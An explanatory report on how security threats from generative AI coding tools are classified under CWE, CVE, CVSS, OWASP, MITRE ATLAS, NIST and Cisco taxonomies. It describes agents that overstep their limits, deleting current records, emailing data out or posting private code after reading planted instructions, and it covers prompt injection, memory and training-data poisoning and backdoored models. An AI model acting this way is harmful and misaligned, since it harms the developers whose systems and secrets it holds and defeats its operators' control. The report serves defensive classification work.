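# How security threats from generative AI in software development are classified

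## How software flaws are named and scored, and where generative AI enters development

Generative AI tools now write, review and deploy software, which creates security threats. Security teams classify threats so they can count them, decide which to fix first, and settle who should fix them. Public systems for this work already exist. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake that can make software exploitable. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives a number to each individual flaw in a product. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a set of judgements about a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. All of these predate current generative AI tools and were designed for programs whose behaviour follows from code that somebody wrote. A language model's behaviour comes from training instead, and people who work on the problem disagree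 about how far the older systems can be extended to cover it.

### Weakness, vulnerability, attack and threat

SQL injection, an old kind of flaw, shows how these four words differ. Many websites fetch data from a database with queries written in a language called SQL. Suppose the programmer of a shop's website builds each search query by pasting the visitor's text into the middle of a line of SQL. Typing a product name brings up a list of products, but a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the query does and may get the customer list.

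The programmer's mistake, mixing outside text into a command without first making it harmless, is a weakness. MITRE, the American nonprofit that maintains CWE, defines a weakness in its *CWE Glossary* as a condition that under certain circumstances "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is the specific flaw in this shop's site, which an attacker can exploit to read data, alter data or make the service unavailable. Many sites may share the weakness, and each then has its own vulnerability. An attack is the act of exploiting a vulnerability. "Threat" is the loosest of the four terms, and the glossary has no entry for it. It ordinarily means a possible source of harm, whether or not anyone has found a flaw yet. For example, the possibility that a thief could copy the shop's customer records is a threat from the day the site opens.

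The same glossary breaks SQL injection into four points in the code. The program reads the input (the interaction point), then checks it incorrectly for dangerous characters (the crossover point). It puts the input into a query and sends that to the database server (the trigger point), and the server processes it (the activation point). In a conventional program, an engineer can identify the line where the check went wrong. Much of the debate about AI is over whether such a line exists when a language model reads the input.

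The popular names for AI threats also mix these levels. "Prompt injection" refers to an attack and "supply chain risk" to a threat, so neither can go straight into a list of weaknesses. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of CWE entries from April 2026, acknowledges that it is still hard to tell common AI attacks from the underlying weaknesses.

### How CWE arranges weaknesses

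As of that April release, CWE listed 944 weaknesses at four levels of abstraction. MITRE judges the level by how many of five details an entry specifies: the behaviour, the property that is wrong, the resource affected, the programming language and the technology. A pillar is the most abstract. A class usually specifies one or two of the five, a base two or three, and a variant three to five.

SQL injection falls under the pillar CWE-707, Improper Neutralization ("neutralization" is MITRE's general term for making sure that data has the right security properties before a program uses it). The class CWE-74, below the pillar, covers all types of injection. SQL injection itself is CWE-89, a base, which is specific enough for a developer to work out how to detect and prevent it. The variant CWE-564 is lower still and covers SQL injection through Hibernate, a Java library.

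The level matters in practice because a developer who hears that a product suffers from CWE-707 learns almost nothing about what to repair, whereas CWE-89 points to the code that builds the queries. Since nearly any threat fits a pillar, a claim that an AI threat fits CWE should say how far down the tree it fits.

Some flaws need more than one entry. In what MITRE calls a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for another. For example, a program may calculate how much memory to reserve and get a number too large to store, which wraps around to a small one. The program then reserves too little memory and writes data past the end of it. MITRE calls the miscalculation "primary" and the overflow "resultant", and the pair is so common that it has its own entry, CWE-680. In a composite, several weaknesses must be present at once, and removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the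 risk. Chains often occur with AI tools, because an incident can begin with text that steers a model and end with an ordinary command injection. Whoever labels the incident has to choose which weakness to name, or name both.

### What a CVE record contains, and who writes it

A CVE record is the public, numbered entry for one vulnerability in one or more products. Its identifier consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require every record to name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type of vulnerability, describe the flaw in English prose and point to at least one public reference. The rules recommend, but do not require, a CWE entry for the type.

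CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign the numbers. In 2026, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reported 510 of them across 42 countries, plus one with no national affiliation. Many are vendors that cover their own products; others are research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. The CNA whose remit best fits the flaw, often the vendor, has the right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, directs another CNA to assign the number.

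So the company that a record could hurt most is frequently the one that writes it. Outsiders can dispute a CNA's decisions, but they do so at a disadvantage. AI developers have also begun to join the system. Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), and the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a role for AI companies whose models find large numbers of flaws. The 2024 rules already bar CNAs from deciding whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, including AI.

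Those models are one reason the system is under strain. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13. A separate tracker, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search code. Both counts had already passed the 96,000 that forecasters expected by the end of the year, a figure given by O'Flaherty (2026) in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. That article also describes plans by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors the program, to improve the program's records.

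A CVE number also does not prove that a flaw exists. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single repository on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs had still reached the US government's official database.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies in new CVE records, usually within an hour. NVD analysts then add information to some of these records. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes four additions: tags that sort the references, a CWE label from a reduced list, CVSS ratings where a score is missing or looks wrong, and a machine-readable statement of which products and versions are affected. Companies use this data in scanners that check their own systems.

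Until April 15, 2026, NIST aimed to do this for every record. It stopped because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 and its analysts could not keep pace, even after working through nearly 42,000 CVEs in a record year (NIST, 2026). The analysts now give priority to flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, software that the federal government uses, and a defined class of critical software. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) summarises the 30 questions that NIST asked the public in August about modernising the database. For now, a CWE label or a score on a flaw in an AI tool may well be the vendor's own, without an independent assessment.

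### What CVSS measures

CVSS rates how severe a vulnerability would be if someone exploited it. Its core is a set of base metrics, which describe the flaw itself and stay the same from one customer to the next. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) lists the base metrics of version 3, which is still widely used. The right-hand column below applies them to the shop's search box.

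| Base metric | What the scorer judges | Search box |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get: over a network, from a neighbouring network, through local access or by touching the machine | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions that the attacker does not control | Low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs to have already | None |
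| User interaction | Whether some other person has to do something, such as open a file | None |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses into components under a different security authority | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality impact | How much the attacker can read | High |
| Integrity impact | How much the attacker can alter | High, if the query can write to the database |
| Availability impact | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High, if the query can delete data |

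Version 4.0 replaces scope with two sets of impact ratings, one for the vulnerable system and one for the systems beyond it. It also adds a metric called attack requirements, which covers conditions that must hold in the target for an attack to work.

A base score leaves out how likely an attack is and how much the affected machine matters to its owner. This has become a common complaint as the number of new records has surged. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams also need data on exploitation, exposure and business impact before they can set priorities. With AI tools, it is also unclear whether scorers can answer questions like "how complex is the attack?", because a model responds differently from one run to the next.

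### Where AI tools enter development

The software development lifecycle (SDLC) is the series of stages that software passes through: requirements, design, coding, build, testing, deployment and maintenance. Generative AI enters mainly at the coding stage, through coding assistants that suggest or write code for a developer. A coding assistant uses a large language model trained on data that included a great deal of public source code. The developer either describes the code they want or lets the tool complete a line as they type. Schreiber and Tippe note that these tools also commonly write documentation, restructure existing code and draft tests.

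A coding agent is a coding assistant that can also read files, run commands, call other services and change repositories, which store a project's code and its history. It works in a loop. A conventional program sends the model a task and some surrounding material, and the model returns text, which may be code or a request for an action such as running the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the material and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is finished or when a person steps in. Some teams approve every command by hand, while others let the agent run commands without approval.

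An agent can therefore be used at any stage of the lifecycle, such as choosing packages during the build or patching a live service during maintenance. It reads text that nobody on the project wrote, including strangers' bug reports, web pages and documentation for third-party packages, and it often works with the developer's own permissions. The five threats arise from these conditions and from how people make models.

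- Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as instructions although it came from an untrusted source. A stranger might plant it in a bug report that a coding agent later reads.
- Insecure generated code is code from a coding assistant that contains a weakness, such as a query open to SQL injection. The label is vaguer than CWE would allow, since MITRE discourages "insecure" in its entries because the word gives no hint of the actual error.
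- Training data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker may do this long before any harm appears, and without ever touching the victim's systems.
- Supply chain risk is danger from components made by others, such as packages, model files, plugins and skills (bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent). Whoever installs one takes on whatever its maker put inside, along with anything an intruder added later.
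- Secret leakage is the exposure of passwords, keys, tokens or private code. An AI tool can cause it by sending a secret to an outside service, or by writing one into a file that later becomes public.

One incident can fall into several categories. For example, a package from a stranger may contain text that gets an agent to send out the developer's keys, which involves supply chain risk, prompt injection and secret leakage.

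### The tool, the model and the output

A "security flaw in AI coding" may mean a flaw in the AI tool, in the model inside it, or in the software the tool produces. These flaws differ in who can fix them and in what a CVE record could include about them.

The tool is conventional software, consisting of the editor, the server behind it, and the code that decides which commands need a person's approval. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a bug in Cursor, an AI code editor, that let repositories run commands before the editor had verified that they could be trusted. The vendor can fix a bug like that with an update, and it is clear which product a CVE record for it should name.

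The model is harder to classify. Its behaviour comes from numerical settings learned in training, so if it follows a planted instruction or repeats a pattern from poisoned data, there may be no line of code to correct. Its maker can retrain it, and the tool's maker can limit what it is able to do, but neither is a patch in the usual sense. It is also unclear whether a record should name the model as the product. Under the CVE rules, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision in such a case after an honest effort should assign a number anyway.

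Generative AI also enters development through the code it produces. Schreiber and Tippe collected 7,703 files from GitHub whose comments credited one of four AI tools. They ran a code scanner over the files and found 4,241 instances of CWE weaknesses, of 77 types; 87.9% of the code had none that the scanner could identify. They gathered the files in February 2024, so the rates describe tools that developers have since replaced. The study also had no matching set of human-written files, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. It does establish that CWE labels apply readily to generated code, since a missing check is the same weakness whether a person or a tool wrote the code.

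The shop's search box could go wrong in each of these places. If the assistant writes the faulty query and the shop publishes it, the flaw is in the output, and any CVE record names the shop's software. The record doesn't have to state who or what wrote the code, so it may not mention the assistant. If the assistant had written the same query for a program used only inside the company, there would normally be no record, because CNAs should not assign numbers to products that were never publicly available. If the assistant's own server pastes users' text into its database queries, the flaw is in the tool and belongs to the vendor. If somebody seeded the training data with bad queries so that the model would favour them, the cause lies in the model, but the vulnerability appears in the shop's software and possibly in that of many other shops.

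The main positions on classification disagree about cases of that last sort. On the existing-categories view, people should use CWE as it is, because most reported AI flaws result from mistakes also found in other software. On the separate-list view, AI threats need their own lists, because a language model can fail in ways that no coding mistake describes. On the data-path view, people should record the lifecycle stage at which a threat enters and the route that data takes from there to the harm.

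## The case for using existing weakness categories

A coding agent contains a language model, but it also relies on conventional software for tasks such as reading files, displaying web pages, checking permissions and running commands. Programmers have made mistakes in that kind of software for decades, and CWE has names for them. Supporters of the existing categories would therefore have a vendor label a flaw "command injection", for example, even if a model wrote the command.

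Two titles from the US agency CISA express the view that AI systems are software: Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring's 2023 article *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, and Spring's talk for VulnCon 2026, a vulnerability conference, *AI Systems Are Software Systems*. MITRE cites both in its April 2026 selection of AI-related weaknesses and has worked out what this view means for CWE labels. The chip maker NVIDIA has applied similar reasoning to CVE records.

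### Attacks and the mistakes behind them

Research on a new technology tends to begin with attacks. According to MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the entry on unchecked AI output, work on AI has so far focused more on attack methods, their effects and defences than on root causes. As a result, most of the names in use describe attacks, and many different mistakes can allow the same attack to succeed.

Suppose somebody hides instructions in a web page that three AI tools read. One tool puts the model's output into an operating system command without checking it (CWE-78). Another displays the output as part of a web page, so a script inside it runs in the user's browser (CWE-79). The third runs with administrator rights it doesn't need and deletes files (CWE-250). All three were hit by prompt injection, but each needs a different fix, and the CWE labels point to those fixes.

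MITRE compares many of these cases to "second-order" SQL injection. The visitor puts the fragment of SQL somewhere harmless, such as the name field of a customer account, instead of in the shop's search box. Later, another part of the program reads the name from the shop's own database and pastes it into a query, because the programmer assumed that data from inside was safe. In an AI tool, the model's output takes the place of the stored name, so the attacker's text arrives indirectly, but the underlying mistake is an old one.

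In the April selection, MITRE argues more generally that the distinction between control (the instructions a language model should follow) and data (the material it should work on) may matter less for CWE than AI researchers suppose. Those researchers often stress that a model has no firm boundary between the two. MITRE's reason is that CWE describes most weaknesses as potentially insecure behaviour, which may come from a design, a line of code, a configuration or something that a model learned from data.

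MITRE adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from common weaknesses. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, from the security vendor Trend Micro, likewise found that three old weaknesses dominate CVEs in language-model tools: code injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery. But most of this evidence concerns software that uses models, where conventional mistakes are to be expected. Faults inside models are less likely to get CVE records, partly because some in the industry think they shouldn't have them. MITRE also acknowledges that there may not be enough well-documented real cases to identify the patterns.

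### Which product a CVE record should name

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a record about an AI flaw should nearly always name the application that uses the model, or the framework that loads and runs it, rather than the model itself, which is a file of numbers called weights. NVIDIA reasons that a vulnerability needs something discrete that a developer can fix, which is usually in the surrounding code.

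The argument rests on a comparison with blind SQL injection. In that attack, the intruder cannot see the contents of a database directly, but can send it queries through a careless application and work out the data one bit at a time. The database functions exactly as its designers intended. Nobody would file a CVE record against it, because the application gave outsiders the access. NVIDIA thinks attacks on models usually follow the same pattern, and proposes two tests for anyone who wants to file a record against a model:

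- Has the model failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property? (Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output.)
- Is the problem unique to this model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it, or does it only restate an attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case, and explains why for each of the main kinds of attack. An attacker who copies a model by sending it large numbers of queries has exploited poor access control or needlessly detailed output. An attacker who gets a model to repeat its training data has exploited a general tendency of models to memorise, which the operator should limit by monitoring queries or adding other protections. If slight changes to a picture of a stop sign lead a vision model to label it a speed limit sign, NVIDIA blames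 the application for failing to detect or contain such inputs.

Its most convincing example is that some model file formats let a file include code that runs as soon as somebody loads it. The danger goes away if the user converts the model to a safer format, so the fault lies in the format or the framework, although people often describe this as an attack by a malicious model. A CVE record that named the model would send users to the wrong place for a fix.

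The tests are less decisive in other cases. If "intended inference function" means only turning inputs into outputs, a model can hardly fail at it, since every output follows from the weights. But a company that trains its model to ignore instructions planted in documents intends more than that, so one could fairly say the model has failed when it follows them. The test of uniqueness assumes that models share their faults roughly equally. If one release follows planted instructions far more often than the next, a CVE record naming the worse release would give users a reason to upgrade, which is a normal use of such records.

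Differential privacy, one of the system-level protections NVIDIA proposes, also fits poorly with the company's argument. The technique limits what an outsider can learn about any one record. In machine learning, developers usually apply it by adding noise during training. This changes the model's weights, which the firm running the application often cannot do.

NVIDIA allows one narrow exception, for training data that somebody has deliberately poisoned to put a backdoor in a particular set of weights. Users can identify that file and avoid it, so a CVE number may be worthwhile. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where data and models came from.

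NVIDIA publishes both models and frameworks, so it has an interest on both sides of the question. Its tests also conflict with the CVE rules. The rules favour assigning a number in doubtful cases, but NVIDIA presumes that a model should not get one.

### How CWE took in AI

MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs* describes an AI Working Group assigned to find and fix gaps in how CWE covers AI. By April 2026, CWE had four entries that MITRE classed as specific to AI.

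CWE-1039 covers products that use machine learning to identify images or sounds but fail to detect or properly handle inputs that someone has altered to produce a wrong identification. It has little to do with coding assistants. MITRE made major changes to it in April 2025 (MITRE, *CWE Version 4.17 Now Available*, 2025).

CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, followed in July 2024. It applies when a product uses a generative model and does not adequately check that the output meets the intended security, content or privacy policy. The working group wrote it in June and July of that year and chose to publish quickly and add detail later. In version 4.17 of the list, MITRE discouraged using it to label real vulnerabilities, saying that the entry might change and that people often misread it. The entry covers only the failure to validate output, but an analyst might apply it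 whenever a model's output played some part in an incident.

MITRE's advice applies the existing-categories view in practice. MITRE has an AI entry, but it asks analysts to look first for a better-known root cause among its older entries. If an attacker added prompts to a model's input or output, analysts should usually choose CWE-77, command injection. If the product passed the output straight to a component that executes code, they should choose CWE-94, code injection. CWE-116 is for products that should have encoded or escaped the output, which means marking special characters so that the next program treats them as plain text.

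The CWE Program announced CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, in November 2024 as its entry for prompt injection. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the developer's directions from the user's text. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the entry held by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that MITRE placed it directly under CWE-77, which officially makes it a kind of command injection. That placement is disputed because language models, unlike databases, have no dependable way to keep data apart from commands.

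The CWE Program added CWE-1434 to its list in September 2025, according to another of its announcements. The entry covers badly chosen settings for running a model, such as "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The weakness is present when the settings produce an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected outputs.

In April 2026 MITRE grouped these four weaknesses with 13 older ones in view 1448. A view is a selection of entries for a particular audience. This one is only for browsing, and MITRE prohibits its use as a label. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* lists the 13 older entries, and the table below sorts them by kind of mistake. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations, not reported cases.

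| General weaknesses | The mistake | How it might appear in an AI coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-77, 78, 94, 95, 1336 | Outside text becomes part of a command, a piece of code or a template | The tool pastes a file name from the model into a command without checking it |
| CWE-79, 116 | The product passes text on without making it safe for its destination | A chat window runs a script that was in the model's output |
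| CWE-22, 434, 502 | The product accepts a file path, an upload or stored data without enough checks | The tool loads a stranger's model file, and code inside the file runs |
| CWE-250, 862 | The product has more rights than it needs, or fails to check whether a user may do something | An agent that only has to read a repository can also delete it |
| CWE-918 | A server fetches an address from outside without checking where it leads | An agent follows a link to a machine on the company's private network |

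MITRE treats one apparently new AI risk as an existing weakness. It lists "Excessive Agency", a term for AI systems having too much freedom to act, as an alternative name for CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges. MITRE also put CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 in both the general group and the AI-specific one, although its summary of the general group describes weaknesses that often appear in products without AI. That description is hard to reconcile with an entry about prompts for language models, which suggests that the boundary between the groups is not yet firm.

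### What the April view leaves out

Prompt injection is the only one of the five threats with its own entry among the 17 in MITRE's view. Insecure generated code has none, but ordinary labels such as CWE-89 (SQL injection) already fit it. CWE-89 is not in the view because MITRE chose the entries to describe products that use or support AI, and the programs people write with those products can contain any weakness on the full CWE list.

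None of the 17 entries covers training data poisoning. The closest, CWE-1039, concerns misleading input to a finished model. No entry specifically covers secret leakage, though CWE-1426 includes output that breaks a privacy policy. Supply chain risk as a whole is also missing, but some entries cover particular mistakes that make it worse. For example, CWE-502, Deserialization of Untrusted Data, covers programs that rebuild stored data without enough checks, which is how some model files can run code.

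A defender of existing categories can point to other CWE entries for two of these threats. An analyst classifying a leaked password can choose among CWE-798 (a password or key written into the code), CWE-532 (sensitive information in a log file) and several others. For third-party components, there are CWE-1395 (Dependency on Vulnerable Third-Party Component) and CWE-1357 (Reliance on Insufficiently Trustworthy Component). These entries are fairly specific, and they apply whether an agent installed the package or a person chose it.

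Poisoning is harder to categorize. CWE-345, Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity, may fit if a team could have checked where its training data came from but didn't. It fits less well if the team checked the source and the planted material got through anyway.

### What changed in CWE 5.0

MITRE released a new version of the list, CWE 5.0, six months later, on October 28. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that this version added 16 weaknesses and, after some removals, has 956. One of the new entries, CWE-1461, covers hardware that behaves differently in simulation than in the finished design.

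MITRE's list of changes shows that the AI-specific group kept the same four members, so none of the 16 new weaknesses belongs to it. MITRE did change the membership of the general group, where one would expect an entry on secrets or outside components, so the omissions described above from version 4.20 may not all remain in version 5.0. Between the two versions, MITRE also revised the research notes on CWE-1426 and the examples for CWE-1427, but it did not change its mapping advice for either entry.

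The larger change is in the format of CWE entries, which have long recorded the stage of development at which a mistake enters and the stage at which a developer can prevent or detect it. These stages came from conventional software and did not always fit AI. In CWE-1426, for instance, MITRE had filed advice about choosing good and bad training examples under "Build and Compilation". At that stage developers turn source code into a working program, which is rather different from training a model.

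CWE 5.0 lets MITRE use custom stages for AI and for hardware. In a test file prepared before the release, MITRE (2026) gave "Prompting" as an example of an AI stage and warned that the stages might change. An entry can also list several stages where a mistake can be introduced. This suits AI tools because a developer may design an agent with too few checks and then make the problem worse when writing its prompts.

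These additions bring CWE only partly closer to the data-path view, because a stage shows when a mistake enters but not which route an attacker's text takes afterwards. Adoption may also be slow. MITRE says the new format will break some existing tools, so it is publishing a parallel version, 4.21, in the old format. That version includes some of the new information only as notes or in reduced form, and a company that has not updated its software may not see the AI stages at all.

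### Whether a familiar label hides the model

The main objection is that conventional labels don't show when a model was involved in a flaw. For example, a coding agent might read a stranger's bug report that contains planted instructions. The model then produces a harmful command, and the tool runs it. If the vendor labels the flaw CWE-78, operating system command injection, a security team that counts its AI-related flaws by label will miss it. A tester who relies on the label may try the usual special characters and never think of trying a plain English sentence like the one that worked.

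MITRE's point about behaviour is a reply to this objection. CWE-78 describes a product that builds a command from outside text and fails to make the text safe, and it applies whether the text came from a web form, a file or a model. The repair is also the same, because the tool should not run unchecked text from any of these sources. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) adds that when analysts use the same weakness labels across many products, they can see patterns that should influence design, testing and the choice of technology. If command injection in AI tools were listed separately, they would miss part of the pattern.

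Analysts can also record the model's role while keeping the older label. MITRE gives the example of a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but not what the model returned. It describes the flaw as a chain in which CWE-1426 leads to CWE-79, cross-site scripting. Vendors sometimes do something similar. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a November 2026 vulnerability in the AI coding tool Kiro Web among 32 that cite CWE-1427, although its title refers to operating system commands.

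This answers the objection only if people use the AI entries, and MITRE's guidance discourages the use of one of them, CWE-1426. An analyst who follows that guidance will often assign only CWE-77 or CWE-94. The label will then correctly identify what needs repair, but the model's role will go unrecorded unless the analyst mentions it in the written description. That seems tolerable for a team fixing one product, but it is a more serious loss for anyone trying to find out how often language models contribute to vulnerabilities.

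The reply also works less well when no conventional mistake follows the model's output. Suppose an agent's job is to read private code and post comments on a public site, and planted text leads it to post some of the code. Nobody has injected a command, and the agent needed both permissions, so CWE-250 does not fit. An analyst could choose CWE-1427, but one who doubted that the developer could have built the prompt any better would need a broader category. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* allows for this, advising that a pillar or class might still apply to a weakness unique to AI. But a label as broad as CWE-707 would do little to help the developer fix the problem.

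## The case for separate AI threat lists

An agent that leaks private code without exceeding its permissions is hard to label in CWE. Supporters of separate AI lists think such cases are common enough to need their own names. They argue that the danger often comes from combining parts that may each be acceptable alone: a model that may follow instructions in a stranger's text, data that strangers can write to, and permissions that turn the model's output into actions.

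Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, call older security models essential but say they do not fully capture the new ways of attacking AI. MITRE therefore built ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and keeps it alongside CWE. Someone who supports separate lists can still use CWE labels for conventional mistakes.

### Harm without a faulty line

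Some of the best examples come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In *Agentic Security*, John Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, describes an agent with a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as a request to clear out old items. An attacker's text leads the agent to treat current records as old and delete them. The agent then sends the data out through an email tool, and it has permission for every action it takes.

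In another of these examples, an attacker plants false facts in an assistant's long-term memory, and the assistant acts on them weeks later, in a conversation that contains nothing malicious. Harm can also occur without an attacker, as when a security agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack, other agents accept its alert, and together they shut down a healthy network.

CWE covers mistakes in design as well as in code, so supporters of existing categories can argue that it applies to these systems because they were badly designed. But applying a CWE label requires identifying the mistake. In the case of the deleted records, the mistake could be letting the agent read untrusted text, letting it delete records, or not asking a person first. Changing any of these might have prevented the harm, yet a sensible team could have accepted each one on its own.

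The separate-list view also leads to different advice. OWASP's 2026 list, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. This advice applies to the whole system, and a team can use it before anyone has written code or found a flaw.

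### What each list contains

The **OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications** ranks risks. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to August 3, 2026. SC Media gives its order as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system stores and retrieves reference material), and improper output handling. "Risk" here covers different kinds of problems. Prompt injection is an attack, information disclosure is an outcome, and excessive agency is a design fault, so one incident can involve all three.

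Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the 2026 edition of the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of risks specific to agents, on December 9, 2025. The ten entries are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. *Skill or Threat?* (2026), a study of agent skills, still cited this edition in November 2026.

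According to Invicti, OWASP now uses the LLM list for models that are components of an application and the agentic list for models that act. A coding agent usually fits both descriptions. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security vendor Mend.io therefore advises companies to sort their AI tools by capability instead of by list. It suggests asking whether a tool can call other systems, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to.

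**MITRE ATLAS** classifies threats by the attacker's technique. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims. One tactic is persistence, which MITRE describes in its July 2026 data as trying to keep a foothold through AI artifacts or software. In September 2025, ATLAS had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025), but those totals are out of date because MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. MITRE also gives each technique a maturity level, which distinguishes attacks that have worked only in research from those with stronger evidence.

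NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal and access. The March 2025 edition gives four goals for attacks on generative AI: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information, and getting it to do things that its maker forbids. Access may mean control over some of the training data or only the ability to send queries. Access matters for defence because someone who can edit one web page has far fewer options than someone who can alter the model. NIST does not present its terms as exhaustive.

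The networking company Cisco sorts attacks by objective ("why") and technique ("how"). *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. It also lists 25 types of harmful content, such as harassment and unauthorised medical advice, which security lists usually omit. These totals are from the first release, in December 2025. Cisco says on the project's web page, *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, that it will update the framework regularly.

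Chang and colleagues also rated the other lists, and only their own framework got a "yes" on all seven of their criteria. They gave ATLAS a "no" for systems with several agents or tools. Three months later, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) listed attacks on trust between agents among ATLAS's strongest areas. MITRE had been adding agent techniques to ATLAS since the autumn, which may explain part of the difference, but Cisco was also comparing rival lists with its own framework.

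### The five threats in each list

The table below matches each threat with the closest entries in the lists. The codes come from the lists themselves, and the last column gives Cisco's technique numbers.

| Threat | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | OWASP agentic list | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning if the text stays in memory | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection | Direct prompting attacks; indirect prompt injection | 1.1 Direct and 1.2 Indirect Prompt Injection |
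| Insecure generated code | No entry of its own; nearest are LLM07 Misinformation and LLM10 Improper Output Handling | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution, but only if an agent runs the code | None if no attacker is involved | None if no attacker is involved | Nearest is 12.2 Insecure Output Handling |
| Training data poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | None; ASI06 covers memory and context, not training | AML.T0020 Poison Training Data | Data poisoning | 6.1 Training Data Poisoning |
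| Supply chain risk | LLM04 Supply Chain | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | AML.T0010 AI Supply Chain Compromise; AML.T0110 AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Supply chain attacks | 9.1 to 9.3, under the objective Supply Chain Compromise |
| Secret leakage | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse if credentials leak; otherwise a result of ASI01 or ASI02 | AML.T0098, on harvesting credentials through agent tools, among others | Attacks on privacy | 8.2 Data Exfiltration / Exposure; 14.1 Unauthorized Access, among others |

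Insecure generated code is the threat that fits the AI lists worst. ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 describe what attackers do, but a coding assistant can write a query open to SQL injection without any attacker involved. OWASP's entry on misinformation covers wrong output that people or programs rely on, which could include bad code, but the older CWE system is clearly better for this threat because its entry for SQL injection, CWE-89, is far more specific.

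Secret leakage is split across the most categories. Cisco puts data that leaves through an agent's tools under privacy violations, credential theft under privilege compromise, and "token theft" under sabotage. OWASP's LLM list has one entry for sensitive information and another for hidden context, meaning the instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved documents that a model receives but the user doesn't see. As Invicti explains, a password in that hidden context also counts as a disclosure of sensitive information, so it belongs under both entries.

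Poisoning and supply chain risk often overlap. NIST treats the poisoning of data for generative models as a kind of supply chain attack, since developers get so much of that data from others. OWASP's LLM list separates the two. Cisco's main list has a separate technique for training data poisoning, but its additional taxonomy of 22 supply chain threats also includes poisoning.

Prompt injection can also overlap with supply chain risk. Sotiropoulos illustrates the agentic supply chain entry with a tool for GitHub. An attacker supplies text that makes the tool's output suggest further steps, which the agent carries out with its own credentials. The attack is a supply chain risk because the agent relied on an outside tool, and prompt injection because it treated text from that tool as instructions.

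### One incident under three entries

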